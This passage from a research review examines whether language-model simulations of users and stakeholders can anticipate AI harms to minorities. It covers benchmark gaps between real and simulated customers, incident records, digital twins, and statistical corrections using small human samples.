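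The developer also decides which harms stay on the tree. The researchers explain the tool with an invented example in which a teacher builds an application that comments on pupils' essays. She finds the suggestion that teachers might lose their jobs irrelevant and deletes it, but another teacher at the school might have kept it.

Stories can have a similar effect on people who know little about a system's users. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated doctors, patients and carers using health applications, then had a model condense each simulation into a five-sentence story. They randomly assigned 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to three groups of 15. One group read no stories, and the second read one story about a benefit and one about a harm. The third explored such stories in a discussion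 with simulated experts. Everyone then described at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system.

The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured their spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers about type i. The value 2 to the power H is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy.

| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
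|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Entropy H | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |
| Equivalent number of equally common types | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Stereotyping, erasing or otherwise misrepresenting social groups | 2 | 12 | 12 |

The stories barely changed how many harms people named but made the harms much more varied. The last row, which adds up five of the types, matters most for minorities. Reading two stories without discussing them increased mentions of these harms as much as reading and discussing them did.

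The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Seven types appeared only in the discussion group, and together they account for 15 answers. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The discussion group's sessions also typically lasted about 10 to 15 minutes longer, and its members could ask for hints, so extra time and prompting may explain part of the difference. The significance tests seem to treat repeated resamples of the same answers as separate observations, which would make almost any difference appear statistically significant.

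Zhao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 150 simulated participants and present the similar pattern as support for their findings. The pattern shows that models write more varied answers after receiving stories, but it is weak evidence about people. The simulated and real participants also differed in which harms they mentioned. In the discussion condition, cultural harms made up 18% of the simulated participants' answers and 3% of the real participants'. Economic loss made up 7% of the real answers, and no simulated participant mentioned it.

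### When to bring in the model

A model can also contribute during a session. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. Zhou and colleagues got their practitioners' risks from the same project. Teams assessed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating kidney transplants, acting as developers at the company that made it.

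For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48% more "impacts" than the teams without it, but this total includes benefits and proposed fixes. The teams with AI listed 96 risks and the teams without it listed 80, a 20% increase. For the kidney system, the counts were 46 and 42. The workshops appear to have had one team for each of ten combinations of system, brainstorming method and AI use, so a single talkative team could account for either difference.

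Expert raters found the chatbot risks from teams with AI more plausible and slightly more severe than those from teams without it, but not more novel (1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale) or more specific to the chatbot. For the kidney system, they rated the risks from teams with AI as more specific but otherwise about the same. Fewer than a quarter of all ideas came directly from the model, so most of any benefit would have to come from prompting people to think of risks themselves.

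Govers and colleagues also observed that people named more systemic and longer-term risks than the model, whose risks were mostly about what the technology could fail to do. Zhou and colleagues' teams named more systemic risks after reading a simulated list, but that list also began with technical failures, such as missing a crisis or giving wrong health advice, and the teams supplied the later consequences themselves. Both studies are consistent with a division of labour in which the model generates possible failures and people work out the consequences.

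After the chatbot sessions, participants who had used the AI assistant were also less anxious about being responsible for such a system than those who hadn't (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5), and more confident about assessing its risks. They were more comfortable with using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). These attitudes could be reasonable if participants had found good fixes, but the study didn't check whether their confidence was justified. An agency's staff could leave a session with a longer list of risks and still worry too little about them.

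The timing of the suggestions also mattered. An early version of the assistant posted ideas every few minutes. Participants found it intrusive, and one called it "patronising". Govers and colleagues changed it to offer hints only on request. Teams then used it mainly when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". Another said that nobody in the team wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas.

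### Does a supplied list limit what people think of?

Those participants were worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the examples one has already seen. A supplied list could free people from repeating obvious risks, or it could keep them from thinking of harms that aren't on it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who takes part. A list is unlikely to limit a developer who knows nothing about benefit claims, but a claimant may know something that the list lacks and might never mention it if the discussion starts with other risks.

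*ECHO* is an extreme case because participants could only choose harms from a fixed list. In that study, 251 students read short scenarios about biased AI in hiring or medical diagnosis and chose up to two harms for each. The researchers left out harms to society as a whole because they considered them too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions, so students could not report such a harm even if they noticed one.

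The main summary also kept only the harms that at least half of respondents chose, or the most often chosen ones if none reached half. Each student responded to two of the 40 scenarios, so each scenario had about 13 respondents. If seven of them chose privacy and five chose lost income, the summary would omit lost income, although a fuller table kept the counts. An agency that summarised its claimants' answers this way would omit many of the harms specific to a minority of them.

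A list can influence people even when they are free to depart from it. Zhou and colleagues found that teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more privacy and security risks than the others (1.5 against 1.0 per team), and they conclude that practitioners' lists often anchor people on conventional risks. Their simulated list may have anchored teams too. It began with a long series of system failures and limitations, and teams that read it named an average of 3.5 such risks, while the other teams named none. The practitioners' list also mentioned some, including false information and outdated training data, so copying can't fully explain the difference.

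The health stories may have worked in a similar way. In one published example, an AI system labels a construction worker as high-risk because it counts his steps but ignores his physical work and traditional diet. A reader is then more likely to think of harms involving culture and identity, which may partly explain the increase in harms to social groups. Those harms can be real even if a story suggested them. But the stories would not help readers think of a harm that the model never wrote about.

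None of these studies measured anchoring directly. A proper test would divide affected people into groups that start from a blank page, a simulated list or a list written by others like them, then count only the harms that appear on neither list. As with harm recall, the total could mislead. Suppose claimants starting from a blank page name 20 common harms and 8 that depend on their illness, while similar claimants given a simulated list name 35 and 4. The total rises from 28 to 39, but the number of harms that only they could have supplied falls from 8 to 4.

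Until someone runs that test, collecting claimants' own concerns first is an easy safeguard. The agency could then use the simulated list to ask about anything they haven't mentioned. Recording the two sets of answers separately would also let it see which harms claimants raised on their own and which the model prompted.

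## Tests against real users and recorded incidents

A forecast of harm is right if the system goes on to hurt the predicted people in the predicted way. Comparing a simulation with what people say doesn't test this, because it leaves out the system. Evidence on this comes from experiments in which real and simulated people use the same system, and from records of past harm.

### Real and simulated customers

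Developers often test AI agents on simulated customers. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to exchange a keyboard, and the agent under test looks up orders and changes them. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database exactly as it should be and its messages to the customer contain the required information.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people play the customer. They recruited about 40 people for each of eight groups and 22 for a ninth. Six groups were American, with White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) each divided into three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks with the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

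To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They took three tasks at each possible score, from no successes to five, so the agent's success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. They then measured how far this simulation was from reality at each of the six levels of difficulty:

error = sum over levels i of wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level.

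| Customers | Agent's success rate | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | |
| SAE speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| SAE speakers, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE speakers, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

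The agent failed AAVE speakers much more often than SAE speakers, and the gap grew from 8 points among the youngest to 19 among the oldest, who included only 22 AAVE speakers. The overall gap remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

The simulated customer could not have predicted this gap, because it had no dialect, age or country. Its single success rate was almost exactly right on average for White SAE speakers but 11 points too high for Black AAVE speakers.

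Adding personas to the simulated customers did not clearly help. When the researchers gave them a typical local name and a home city, the agent succeeded 55.6% of the time with "Indian" customers, 51.1% with "Kenyan" ones and 47.8% with "Nigerian" ones. All three rates were higher than those with real users, and the rate for India was further off than the original 50%. Measured level by level, however, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The personas covered only these three countries, so we don't know whether a simulated AAVE speaker would have revealed the largest gap.

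AAVE and SAE speakers wrote messages of about the same length and were polite in about a fifth of them, while simulated customers were polite in 39%. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model, in 39% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 25% of SAE speakers'. A simulation could reproduce both groups' message length and politeness and still miss this difference in errors.

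Some of the error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that fails five times out of five may still succeed on a later run. If every underlying success rate were equally likely beforehand, we would expect such tasks to succeed about 14% of the time. Americans succeeded on them 31% of the time, so chance could account for almost half of the apparent error at that level. Chance can't explain the gap between AAVE and SAE speakers, because they did the same tasks. But race and dialect coincided completely in this sample, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

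### What counts as a failure

Benchmark scores may also differ from customers' own judgments of whether an agent succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people try 165 τ-bench tasks with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who built the network of simulated stakeholders.) People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. The 11-point gap in *Lost in Simulation* is in benchmark scores, so the gap in how often the agent let people down could be smaller or larger.

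The same team compared 31 simulated customers with the real ones. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to supply every detail at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. The participants came from one mostly English-speaking US population, so we can't tell from this larger study whether the simulations were worse for some groups.

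Conversations with simulated customers also fail for different reasons than those with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62% of the real failures to the customer, but only 40% of the simulated ones. "Customer error" includes misunderstandings and ambiguous requests, which a benefits agency needs to know about. A claimant who misreads a question and loses a payment is harmed whoever is to blame, and a simulated claimant who follows every instruction would not reveal that harm.

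Simulated users that score highly for realism can still have such blind spots. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work. Four existing methods of scoring simulated users each detected between zero and six of the faults. Some combined scores favoured the users who approved broken work. The team's own method detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed.

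Real and simulated users may fail at different tasks even when their overall success rates match, so *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also compares paired sessions. It checks whether the two sessions in each pair have the same outcome and, when both fail, whether they fail for the same reason.

### Simulated users and disabled people

*UXAGENT* (2025) shows how a team might test a website with simulated users. The team supplies an example persona and a mix of demographics, and a program generates thousands more personas. Each simulated user then pursues a goal, such as buying a sofa, on the real site. A fast process reads the page and picks the next click while a slower one reviews what has happened, and both write to a shared memory. Afterwards the team can watch a replay and interview the simulated user.

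Five usability researchers examined the records of 60 simulated users on a shopping site. They found the behaviour "not like real humans" but the data "very helpful" for improving a study. This evaluation collected the researchers' opinions and did not test whether real shoppers would run into the same problems. The tool's developers recommend it for rehearsing a study with people, not for replacing it.

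Before the agent reads a page, the software simplifies the code and gives every clickable element a name. This could hide the barrier the team needs to find, because blind people who use screen readers often meet buttons and images that have no name. Missing or vague descriptions of images and other non-text content are the accessibility problem that researchers most often tackle with language models, according to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the field.

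Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison with real disabled users in *A11y-CUA Dataset*. They recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday computer tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47 of the 60 under normal conditions, 25 when it could use only the keyboard, and 17 when it saw a magnified part of the screen.

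These restrictions made the agent worse at the tasks without making it behave like a blind or low-vision person. Some blind and low-vision participants moved through items one by one, others jumped between them with shortcuts, and they switched methods when one failed. The keyboard restriction imitates only the input side of using a screen reader. The researchers were testing whether agents could assist blind people, not stand in for them, so they didn't give the agent a blind persona. But a team that treated the agent's 35 keyboard-only failures as a forecast would be mixing barriers in the software with the agent's own trouble using a keyboard.

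Simulated users can also make the opposite error, succeeding where real people would fail. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), a model navigated mobile apps well but did not behave like human testers, so it could easily miss the places where people get lost.

Telling a model about an impairment doesn't solve this. The models in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) had a lot of knowledge about colour blindness, but still answered as if they had ordinary colour vision, even after the researchers added descriptions or example images. A poor imitation can also cause harm. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research on how briefly imitating a disability can lower designers' opinion of what disabled people can do. A team that watched an agent fail 43 of 60 magnified tasks might likewise underestimate people with low vision.

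### Developers' and researchers' lists against incidents

Incident records cover a wider range of harms than shopping tasks do. Rao and colleagues collected model cards and compared the risks developers listed in them with 967 risks from academic frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is built on press reports. They used GPT-4o to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into seven types, and kept a label only if GPT-4o assigned it in at least two of three attempts.

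| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks developers identified concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). These were real problems, making up 27% and 24% of incidents. Developers most clearly missed deliberate misuse, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone made up 15% of incidents.

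A good list of possible harms names each harm once, however common it is, so there is no reason to expect its percentages to match those of incidents. The developers' figures also count duplicates, which make up most risk sections, so one popular model's warnings can appear thousands of times.

Matching types of harm also hides who was hurt, which is the larger problem for minorities. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. A developer's warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces" could belong to the same type, but it doesn't mention immigrants or money, so nobody could have used it to protect those immigrants.

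The comparison included no simulated stakeholders, so it doesn't directly measure how well they would do, but it gives a standard for them to beat. A simulated recent immigrant who described that scam in advance would have added something that few developers had written down.

### Harms that people describe online

Social media is a faster source and doesn't depend on journalists. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged 575,000 as being about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. In a check of 50 flagged posts, 35 were about such harm.

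In more than 70% of the posts, people described harm to themselves. The posts included details missing from the academic framework used for comparison. For example, delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and job applicants complained about automated interviews that didn't properly accommodate disabilities. In about 8,500 posts, people expressed grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, and the number of these posts rose sharply within days of such changes. The academic framework also included broad harms that rarely appeared on Reddit, such as the concentration of power.

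A list like this could be used to test whether a simulation anticipates harm, but only for people who post on Reddit, who are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues warn that their list probably under-represents harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. The list also includes fears as well as actual events. For example, one person was terrified that a chatbot company would leak their deleted conversations, though this hadn't happened. Anxiety can be a harm in itself, but the study doesn't show whether such worries predict later events.

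### People who can't complain in public

Incident databases have similar gaps. They rely on press reports, mostly in English, and the press favours surprising or controversial events. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that this may favour some harmed groups over others and leave out harms that nobody has yet investigated or put into words. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that the records over-represent large AI companies from the English-speaking world. An AI system used by a local benefits office is much less likely to make the news.

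The two databases behind *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also exclude harm that builds up over months, because they define an incident as a single event. Even when a case is recorded, the record may not include the harmed person's own account. In all 1,331 incidents involving children that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined, the account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

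An invented example shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose a benefit-screening system wrongly stops payments to 1,600 claimants with a settled address and 400 who are homeless. The press or a campaign group picks up 80 of the first group's cases (5%) and 2 of the second's (0.5%).

| | Payments wrongly stopped | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Settled address | 1,600 | 80 |
| Homeless | 400 | 2 |
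| Homeless people's share | 20% | 2.4% |

A simulation that predicted none of the homeless claimants' cases would still match 98% of the records. If it correctly predicted a harm that only homeless people suffer, that harm might not appear in the records, and the prediction would be scored as a false alarm.

A rising count also doesn't prove that a system is getting more dangerous. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate three things that a raw count combines: how often each use causes harm, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to report the result. They searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their estimate rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 12 matching records for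 2025 described individual people. Three others were safety tests, and three summarised many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

Official reporting may not fill the gap soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

### Why a test on past incidents flatters a model

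The easiest way to check a simulation is a backtest. A researcher describes a system that went wrong years ago, asks simulated stakeholders to list its possible harms, and compares the list with what happened. But the model's training data probably includes accounts of the incident, so a match is weak evidence that the simulation can anticipate harm.

Suppose a model can name every harm it has read about and a share f of those it has not. If a share k of the test incidents appeared in its training text, its score will be

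measured recall = k + (1 − k) × f

If a model recalls 80% of the recorded harms from its training data and foresees 20% of the rest, it scores 84%. On a new system whose harms nobody has written about, it would find only 20%. The score is also inflated most for harms that received the most coverage, and least for harms to groups that the press ignores.

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench, whereas newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, the agent's success rate was about 9 points higher than with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable or because it had already seen the tasks.

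Removing the system's name from the description is a weak remedy, since a model may still recognise a famous case from its details. Hindsight can also bias the description. A researcher who knows that mismatched medical letters caused the harm is likely to mention medical letters when describing the system. It is safer to use only incidents that happened after the model's training ended, turn off web search, and test for memorised cases. That leaves far fewer incidents, which still come from the same uneven records.

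A backtest has some value, because recalling old failures is a legitimate way to foresee similar ones. If an agency plans a system much like one that failed elsewhere, a model that recalls the earlier case could help it a great deal. But the score mostly measures recall, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can foresee harms that are new or that no one reported.

### Registering a forecast before release

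A more direct test would be to record the forecast before a system's release and then check what happened to each group. None of the studies described so far did this. The method is not complicated, but it would take time and money.

The benefits agency would first lodge the simulation's complete output with an independent body, along with the model version and the prompts. Each forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Mengesha and colleagues offer a useful format for questions about incidents, which specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. Using this format, the agency might ask how many claimants with a fluctuating illness whose claims the system screens will lose payments for at least four weeks in the first six months. The agency should also register a list of predicted harms that its own staff wrote unaided and one from a consultation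 with claimants. Without those lists, nobody could tell whether the simulation added anything.

After release, researchers would sample people from the agency's records instead of waiting for complaints. They would include extra people from small groups and look for people missing from the records, such as landlords, claimants' children and those who gave up applying. Interviews would take place by phone and in person, with interpreters where necessary. Interviewers would ask open questions before mentioning any forecast, then ask people to rate how bad each harm was, so that severity could be tested separately. Comparing screened claimants with similar unscreened ones would help separate the system's effects from hardship that would have happened anyway.

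Two judges who don't know each forecast's source would then match forecasts to harms, using rules fixed in advance. For each group, they would calculate harm recall and the false alarm rate, which is the share of forecasts about that group that did not come true. The results might look like these invented ones.

| Group | Harms found | Forecast in advance | Recall | All forecasts | False alarms |
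|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants in stable health | 20 | 16 | 80% | 24 | 33% |
| Claimants with fluctuating illnesses | 15 | 6 | 40% | 30 | 80% |
| Landlords | 5 | 2 | 40% | 4 | 50% |

Overall recall would be 60%. The simulation made the most forecasts about the ill claimants, but most of those forecasts were wrong, and it missed most of what happened to these claimants. A model that relied on stereotypes of illness could easily produce this pattern.

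The samples would have to be fairly large. If a harm affects 5% of a group, a random sample of 59 people has a 95% chance of including at least one affected person. For a harm that affects 1%, the same chance requires 299 people. With smaller samples, a "false alarm" may be a real harm that the researchers failed to find. The test would also need to cover many systems before anyone could compare groups with confidence, because finding 6 of 15 harms in one system is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

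The hardest problem is how to handle a forecast that looks right. If the agency reads it and fixes the fault, the harm never happens and the forecast counts as a false alarm. Sealing the forecasts until the test ends would avoid this, but withholding a warning that people might lose their homes would be indefensible. A reasonable compromise is for an independent reviewer to read every forecast and pass on any serious warning at once. The agency would record what it changed in response, and the researchers would score those forecasts separately, perhaps by checking whether the original design contained the fault.

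## Attempts to make simulations more faithful, and how to check them

Researchers have tried several ways to make simulated people answer more like real ones. Changing the prompt format or using a base model brings modest gains at best. More ambitious methods give the model detailed data about real individuals, adjust the mix of simulated people, train the model on real answers, or correct its results with a small human sample. These methods all depend on real data, which is usually scarcest for small groups.

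### Two hours of interview per person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built their digital twins from the two-hour interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. (They are a different team from the Park and colleagues who simulated autistic students.) The same people answered the GSS and other questionnaires, then repeated them two weeks later. In the study's latest version, Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview, questionnaire answers or both, and predicted their answers to questions it had not seen them answer.

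People gave the same GSS answer the second time in only 79.5% of cases, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to be right every time. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation gets right / share the person repeats two weeks later

With the interview alone, the simulation was right 69.4% of the time, which gives a score of 69.4/79.5, or 87%. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would score 75%, so the last column below measures how much of the gap between that score and people's own consistency each method closes.

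| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and questionnaires | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own earlier answers | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Richer data helps, and it narrowed several gaps in accuracy between groups. This table gives each gap, in percentage points, between the groups the simulation predicted best and worst.

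| Groups defined by | Demographic profile | Interview and questionnaires | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

With interviews alone, however, the accuracy gap between racial groups doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points, so every racial group probably gained, but some gained less than others. Interviews may still keep models from making "race-based generalizations as often", as Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quotes Joon Sung Park as saying.

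A team might not need the full two-hour interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the interviews helped partly because they covered many of the same topics as the questions. They contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. An interview about a claimant's life is unlikely to mention a screening system that doesn't exist yet.

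The extra data also did not improve predictions of behaviour. In five games played for real money, the simulations with the most data were no closer to people's choices than a prediction of the average choice. Challenging a wrong decision is also behaviour, so an interview about a claimant's opinions may not show whether they would do it.

### Funhouse mirrors

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins on unfamiliar questions. The researchers invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as privacy, politics and hiring algorithms, and gave their twins the same tasks. The studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people.

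To measure accuracy, Peng and colleagues divided the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted this from 1. The twins scored 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734.

The twins were better at ranking people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they simulated, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, while twins might give 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point per person, but only the twins show who feels less in control. Twins like these could help a team decide whom to interview first, but not estimate how badly a harm would affect each person.

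Peng and colleagues group the errors into five distortions.

| Distortion | What the twins did |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Answered more like demographic simulations than like the people they represented |
| Representation bias | Were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views |
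| Ideological bias | Expressed more trust in other people and in technology |
| Hyper-rationality | Knew more and reasoned better than people did |

The last two matter most for anticipating harm from AI. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If the same happened with benefit screening, a panel of twins would understate claimants' objections. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. Such a twin would respond as if the claimant understood the agency's letter and knew how to appeal, so its answers would miss the harm to a claimant who didn't.

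The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues tested mostly familiar survey topics with a newer model, while Peng and colleagues used new tasks and mainly GPT-4.1. The newer model alone doesn't explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues got no better results overall with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In their latest version, Park and colleagues measured eight distortions and found that combining interviews with questionnaires reduced seven of them by roughly half. The combination did not reduce excessive rationality in the money games.

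Findings about political lean also conflict. Columbia DAPLab, a research group involved in the twins project, reports that richer descriptions can make simulated answers more progressive, whereas Park and colleagues found almost no political lean with theirs. Detailed data seems to help most when it covers the topic in question. The poor results from Pew's twins are another reason not to assume that it will help on other topics.

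### Correcting the mix of simulated people

A set of simulated people can also be wrong because it contains too many members of one group and too few of another. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, checked one million fictitious South Korean profiles published by the chip company Nvidia. They divided the profiles into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared each cell's share with official statistics. Their measure was the total variation distance:

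TVD = ½ × sum over cells of |share of profiles − share of population|

This is the largest possible error in the share of any group that combines these cells. It was only 1.81 percentage points when measured against the April 2026 resident register. Weighting can remove most of the remaining error by counting people from under-represented cells more heavily.

Weighting changes how much each group counts, but not what its simulated members say. Suppose 20% of real claimants but only 5% of simulated claimants have a fluctuating illness, and the agency asks whether a fault is serious.

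| | Stable health say yes | Fluctuating illness say yes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real claimants | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Simulated, wrong mix | 30% | 40% | 30.5% |
| Simulated, corrected mix | 30% | 40% | 32% |

Correcting the mix removes 1.5 points of a 7.5-point error. The estimate for the ill claimants is still 30 points too low, and reweighting cannot fix that. Song and Hong call demographic alignment "necessary but not sufficient" for valid answers.

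The choice of official statistics also determines who counts as part of the population. The profiles were closest to the 2024 census figures for Korean nationals (0.56 points), but those figures leave out more than 1.9 million adult foreign residents, so a simulation could match them perfectly and still contain no migrants. Matching sex, age and province also doesn't ensure the right number of people who are disabled, homeless or chronically ill.

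### Training on real answers

Another repair trains the model on what real people said. According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), recent work trains models to match the full range of a subgroup's answers to each question. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum over answers k of p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the share of real members who chose answer k, and q_k is the probability the model gives it. The penalty grows rapidly when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that some members chose, so it discourages flattening.

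Survey results for a small group are unreliable, however, so training a model on them would teach it the survey's sampling error along with the group's views. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* adds that it is hard to predict how much real data this training requires.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' answers to the GSS questions and tested it on others. Training raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model was given interviews and questionnaires. A model trained with only demographic profiles reached 62.2%, which is lower than the untrained model achieved with interviews and questionnaires. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly found, using ratings of texts, that training didn't enable a model to predict a new person's answers from a few demographic traits.

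The trained model had also seen other people's answers to the test questions. When Peng and colleagues gave new questions to a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data, it did no better overall than the ordinary model. Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour in experiments, did worse.

These overall figures don't show whether training helps minorities as much as everyone else. Park and colleagues suggest testing whether training on differences between subgroups would improve predictions of how small groups respond to an experiment. Without such results, a benefits agency has little reason to expect training on general surveys to improve its forecasts for ill claimants.

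### Correcting the result with a few real people

A team can also leave the simulation as it is and measure its error. The agency simulates the answers of a large number N of its claimants, then asks a random sample of n of them the same question:

estimate = mean simulated answer over N cases + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) over n real people

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a simulation predicts that 30% of all claimants would call a fault serious. For a sample of 50 real claimants, it predicts 28%, but 48% of them call the fault serious. Because the simulation was 20 points too low for the sample, the agency adds 20 points to the 30% and estimates that 50% of all claimants would do so.

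The same sum can be written as 48% + (30% − 28%). The human answers provide the estimate of 48%, and the simulation only adjusts for chance in who was selected. It predicts that 28% of these 50 people would call the fault serious, compared with 30% of claimants in general, so the estimate goes up by 2 points. An error that affects every simulated answer equally cancels out in the subtraction.

The correction therefore removes bias, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of interviews. That depends on how well the simulation predicts which people will say yes. If N is very large, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the variance of the difference between human answers Y and simulated answers S:

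Var(Y − S) = Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2ρ × √(Var(Y) × Var(S))

where ρ is the correlation between them. If both variances are 0.25, as for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, and the correlation is 0.1, the result is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.45. The human answers alone have a variance of only 0.25. With 50 people, the standard error would be 9.5 points with the correction and 7.1 without it, so the agency would have done better to ignore the simulation.

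The solution is to give the simulation less weight:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean over N − simulated mean over n)

When the variances are equal, the best λ is the correlation ρ, and the variance becomes 0.25 × (1 − ρ²). The table shows how many people the agency would have to ask to match the precision of 100 human answers used alone.

| Correlation | People needed at full weight | People needed at the best weight |
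|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 |

The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies had an average correlation of 0.20, which would let the agency do about four fewer interviews in every hundred. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because the agency would have to estimate the best weight from the same small sample.

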